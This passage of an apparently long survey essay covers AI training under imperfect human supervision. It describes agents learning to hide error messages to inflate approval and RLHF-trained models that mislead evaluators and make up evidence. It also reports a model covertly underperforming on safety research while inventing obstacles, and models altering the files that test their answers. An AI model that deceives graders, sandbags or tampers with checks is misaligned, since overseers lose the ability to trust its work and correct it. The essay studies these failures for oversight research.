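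In one of Wiliński and colleagues' experiments, the learner appeared to overtake its teacher. They fixed the reward after its first fit and used it to train a model that had already learned to copy the demonstrations. GPT-5.1's answers were longer than the original model's, so the reward favoured length. The trained model's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated a random answer from the model as more expert-like than a random expert answer about 92% of the time. Yet judges preferred the model's answers to the original model's only 58.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% for copying alone. The reward was useful near the demonstrations but misleading beyond them. Refitting the classifier during training kept the answers at about 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table, but it did so by pulling the model back towards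 the demonstrations.

None of the language-model experiments shows a learner ahead of its expert. In Countdown, GPT-5 supplied the expert answers and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve, so the expert had a perfect score on the rest. The expert's score is also perfect in DeepMath, where the demonstrations are the correct answers. PARED's win rates compare the trained model with an earlier version of itself, not with GPT-5.1. A learner could do better than the expert in creative writing, but RARO's poems lost to the poets' three times in four. VARL raised the share of its stories that a language model preferred to human ones from 2% to 22%. Both methods did much better than copying, but their win rates were still far below the 50% that would mean equality with the human writers.

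A convincing test needs experts who make mistakes and a measure of success that plays no part in training. In chess, researchers could take games by club players, remove the results, and train three programs on the moves. The first would copy the players, including their mistakes. The second would always play the move to which the first gives the highest probability, which removes many of the mistakes. The third would learn a reward and maximise it. All three would then play opponents of known strength. If the third program beat both the club players and the second program, learning a reward would have improved its play by more than consistency alone. If it only equalled the second program, the simpler method would have worked as well.

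Researchers could then repeat the experiment with stronger players. If the condition on reward error holds, the learner's lead should shrink and eventually vanish, unless its reward becomes more accurate as its teachers improve. A similar experiment in medicine could replace the chess results with diagnoses that later tests confirm or refute, but the doctors' original mistakes would have to stay in the demonstrations.

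## Whether supervisors can judge what they cannot see or do

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand sometimes moved between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it were holding the ball, and the evaluators approved these attempts even though it had not grasped it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this as an early example of people rewarding what they believed the learner had done.

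A mistaken supervisor is in one way worse than an absent one, because the learner receives a wrong reward with no sign that it is wrong. If the supervisor is absent, the learner can detect that a reward is missing and plan around it. Supervisors may make mistakes because they see too little, as with the robot hand, or because they lack the skill to interpret what they see, as when someone reads an attempted proof that is beyond them.

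### Hiding an error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies supervisors who see only part of what happens. The supervisor looks at a record of two attempts, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training treats this preference as a comparison of the attempts themselves, so it finds the policy that looks best to the supervisor on average.

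In one example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use graphics chips. The supervisor sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which the supervisor dislikes, so a hidden failure scores one point lower than a visible one.

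Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there (a return of 1) or hidden a failure (a return of −5). A supervisor who thinks these equally likely values such a log at −2.

| | CUDA installs | CUDA fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors logged, true return | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors logged, as the supervisor sees it | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
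| Errors hidden, true return | 11 | −5 | 3 |
| Errors hidden, as the supervisor sees it | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is half a point worse than logging them but looks a full point better to the supervisor, so the agent learns to hide them. The supervisor is already quite suspicious, but would have to be more than 5/6 sure that a bare log conceals a failure to prefer that the agent log errors.

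A supervisor who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten. The agent should stop after installing the driver and collect its 1 point, because trying to install CUDA averages −2.5. But a supervisor who is 90% sure that a bare log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, and to log the failure, because the supervisor rates that higher than stopping.

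Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors "deceptive inflation" and the pointless attempt "overjustification". They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They also prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever training prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, provided the same events always produce the same observations. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its average return as the supervisor sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the supervisor overestimates the return and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

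J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the chosen policy has a lower J than the best policy but a higher J_obs, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means the supervisor either overestimates the chosen policy more than the best one (deceptive inflation) or underestimates it less (overjustification).

The problem would disappear if the supervisor knew exactly which policy the agent followed and reasoned perfectly about its effects, because their estimates would be right on average even if they never read a log. But a supervisor who knew that much would have little need to judge individual attempts.

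### Correcting for what the supervisor believed

If training accounted for the evaluators' belief that the robot hand was holding the ball, it could treat their praise as praise for grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction with a simulated supervisor whose beliefs were known. They tested it on four cases in which standard training chose the wrong policy. Training that accounted for the supervisor's beliefs chose the right policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

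The correction failed in the CUDA example when the supervisor, seeing a successful installation, thought the agent was as likely to have suppressed errors as not. The log is the same in both cases, so the supervisor's choices depend only on the average of the two rewards. The true reward is 11 in each case, but rewards of 21 with errors suppressed and 1 without would produce exactly the same feedback. A learner that inferred those values would go on hiding errors.

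Lang and Forré extend the idea to supervisors who see everything but misunderstand some of it. They point out that nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, and assume instead that people think in terms of features. Let λ list how strongly each feature is really present in some behaviour, let ε list how strongly the supervisor believes it is present, and let R list how much the supervisor likes each feature. Then

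true value = λ · R, and feedback = ε · R.

In one example, a reviewer scores code and misses a security vulnerability. Suppose a sound program scores 1, a program with an unnoticed vulnerability also scores 1, and a program with a noticed vulnerability scores −9. A learner that is given what the reviewer noticed can infer that a vulnerability should lower the score by 10, so the second program should have scored −9. If the reviewer had never noticed any vulnerability, the scores would contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that favoured them would fit the scores equally well.

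The learner can recover the true value of every possible behaviour if it knows λ and ε and if the supervisor's beliefs are varied enough. More precisely, it is sufficient that the real features of any behaviour ξ are a weighted sum of the features that the supervisor believed were present in the observations o:

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) ε(o).

Applying the same weights Z to the supervisor's feedback then gives the true value of ξ. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. If the beliefs are not varied enough, prior knowledge about what the supervisor could want may supply the missing information.

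The main difficulty is knowing λ and ε. Armstrong and Mindermann's result on irrational agents implies that they cannot be inferred from the feedback alone, so somebody or something has to know that the praised program is vulnerable. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute for the supervisor's real model also works if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the real model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain a person's concepts among many others. However, a substitute that allows for more kinds of supervisor can leave more ambiguity about the reward. The work is purely theoretical and does not test whether such a model would describe a real reviewer well enough.

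### Assistants that hide things to help

Forbidding an AI system to hide anything from its supervisor would sometimes make a perfectly well-meaning assistant less useful, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They study assistance games in which neither partner sees everything. An action interferes with observation if it gives the person less information than another action that otherwise has the same effects.

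In the main example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, and it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person choosing at random succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and always with the filtered one.

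Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it has no information that the person lacks, or if it can tell the person what it knows. They expect assistants to still have an incentive to interfere in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. They also prove that the person and the assistant can always reach the best result with an assistant policy that, taken as a whole, withholds nothing useful. For example, a person who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the filtered list than from the full one.

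An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone must choose between two computers that both lack graphics chips. The assistant can make one appear to have them, learn which kind of computer the person prefers, and use this when it schedules later jobs. It doesn't need to do this if it and the person can talk freely.

Interference can also help people who make mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings. The worse one is worth 0 points, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 averages 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual's reader chooses slightly better than the summary's reader when the difference between settings is large,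 but loses more by making many mistakes when the difference is small.

A simulation with five products and no real people gave similar results. The simulated person knew one attribute of each product, the assistant knew another attribute of some of them, and the assistant could hide products' values from the person. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding so much that it effectively made the choice. With a more reliable person, it had to balance what it could communicate by hiding values against the information this destroyed. When the assistant had no private knowledge, hiding values only did harm.

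Emmons and colleagues analyse an agent that installs software and can choose whether to log errors. The agent turns logging on, so the person can run an experiment worth 1 point if the installation worked and avoid losing 2 points if it failed. This agent maximises a reward it shares with the person, whereas Lang and colleagues' agent maximises the person's approval. A supervisor who finds something missing from a log therefore can't tell from that alone whether the system was helping. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they withhold information and let users override them.

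### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes language models mislead real people. It used two models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

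For the reading task, they trained the model with a reward model that predicted either people's judgements of similar arguments or users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

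The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the share of wrong answers they approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and the share of all their judgements that were mistaken.

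| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Mistaken judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. After a model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. They made at least as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

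The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. On the reading task, the model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than training in general, probably made the models more misleading.

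Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors by examining the model's internal activity. Their detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but hardly better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead by itself.

The experiment shows that people in a hurry become easier to mislead, but it does not show that the tasks were beyond human judgement. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so more time might have prevented many of the mistakes. The models are also small and old by current standards. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability or try more detailed forms of feedback.

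More recent evidence on experts is less direct. Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of disagreement among physicians used existing verdicts, so it did not test whether training a model on a physician's approval makes the physician easier to mislead.

### Supervisors who don't do the judging

Commercial raters may work under more pressure than the people in experiments. Fortune (2023) reported that a former rater of Google's Bard chatbot complained of getting as little as two minutes for an answer that would take 15 minutes to verify.

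Some raters have handed the work to AI. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for this. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Internal documents forbid contractors to use AI for their work and reviewers to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

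Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. One person's account doesn't show how common this is, but even a small share of such raters would noticeably distort a reward. Suppose honest raters prefer the quiet delivery nine times in ten, which implies w = 3.2 at β = 1. If one rater in ten answers at random, the overall preference falls to 86% and the inferred w to 2.8. If that rater reverses every judgement instead, they fall to 82% and 2.5. AI-written judgements are harder to correct for, because their errors may resemble those of the model in training.

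### Learners that aim at the grader

In Lang and colleagues' theory, an agent can learn to hide errors without representing the supervisor, because hiding them earns more reward. A more capable model might learn to work out what its grader wants and provide that, which could let it adapt to the grader's mistakes without discovering each one by trial and error. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models try to give graders what they want, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

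Models can also do poor work without revealing it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so seeking a high grade doesn't explain it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

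A supervisor who sees only one failed attempt can't easily tell whether the task was too hard or the model held back. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had matched tasks. Supervisors will often lack these when they give a model work nobody has done before.

### Where a formal check can replace the judge

A program can check some kinds of work, so nobody has to judge whether the result is convincing. A proof checker, for example, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is, and accepts a valid one even if no human could have found it.

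Even when a computer has checked a proof, someone still has to decide whether the theorem answers their question. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Two months later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of the same behaviour with no outside force. Both results are correct, but a proof checker can't determine which one matters for a particular purpose.

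Formal checks can also cover software if someone can state precisely what a program should do. A proof that the program meets this specification covers every input, while tests cover only the inputs someone chose. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed the evaluators' tests but were still wrong. The learner must also be unable to tamper with the check. Models that Damani and colleagues trained on a faulty verifier learned to alter the file that tested their answers.

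Given a map of the hospital and a list of travel times, a formal checker could prove that a delivery plan meets every deadline and never sends two carts into the same lift. It could not prove that the map is accurate or that not disturbing the patients is worth three minutes. Formal checks therefore remove the need to judge long chains of reasoning, but people still have to judge the assumptions and the goal.

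### Testing whether expert judgement holds up

Researchers could study when expert judgement fails by asking experienced programmers to judge programs that models write to precise specifications. They would train the models on the programmers' approval alone, and use formal checks, which the programmers would not see, only to measure how often the programmers approved incorrect programs. Some programmers would have ten minutes per program and others a whole day. Some would see only the finished program and others a complete record of how the model produced it. The experiment would include models both weaker and stronger than the programmers.

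If training no longer increased wrong approvals when the programmers had a day and the full record, the main problem would be how much time supervision takes. If wrong approvals still rose with the strongest models, supervisors would need help that adds to their own judgement, not just more time.

The programmers could also write down what they believed each program did. Researchers could then correct the feedback for those beliefs, as Lang and Forré propose, and test whether models trained on the corrected feedback produced fewer wrong programs that the programmers approved. Success would show that the method works where a precise specification exists. It would be weaker evidence for tasks such as medical advice, where researchers would first need another way to find out what the expert had missed.
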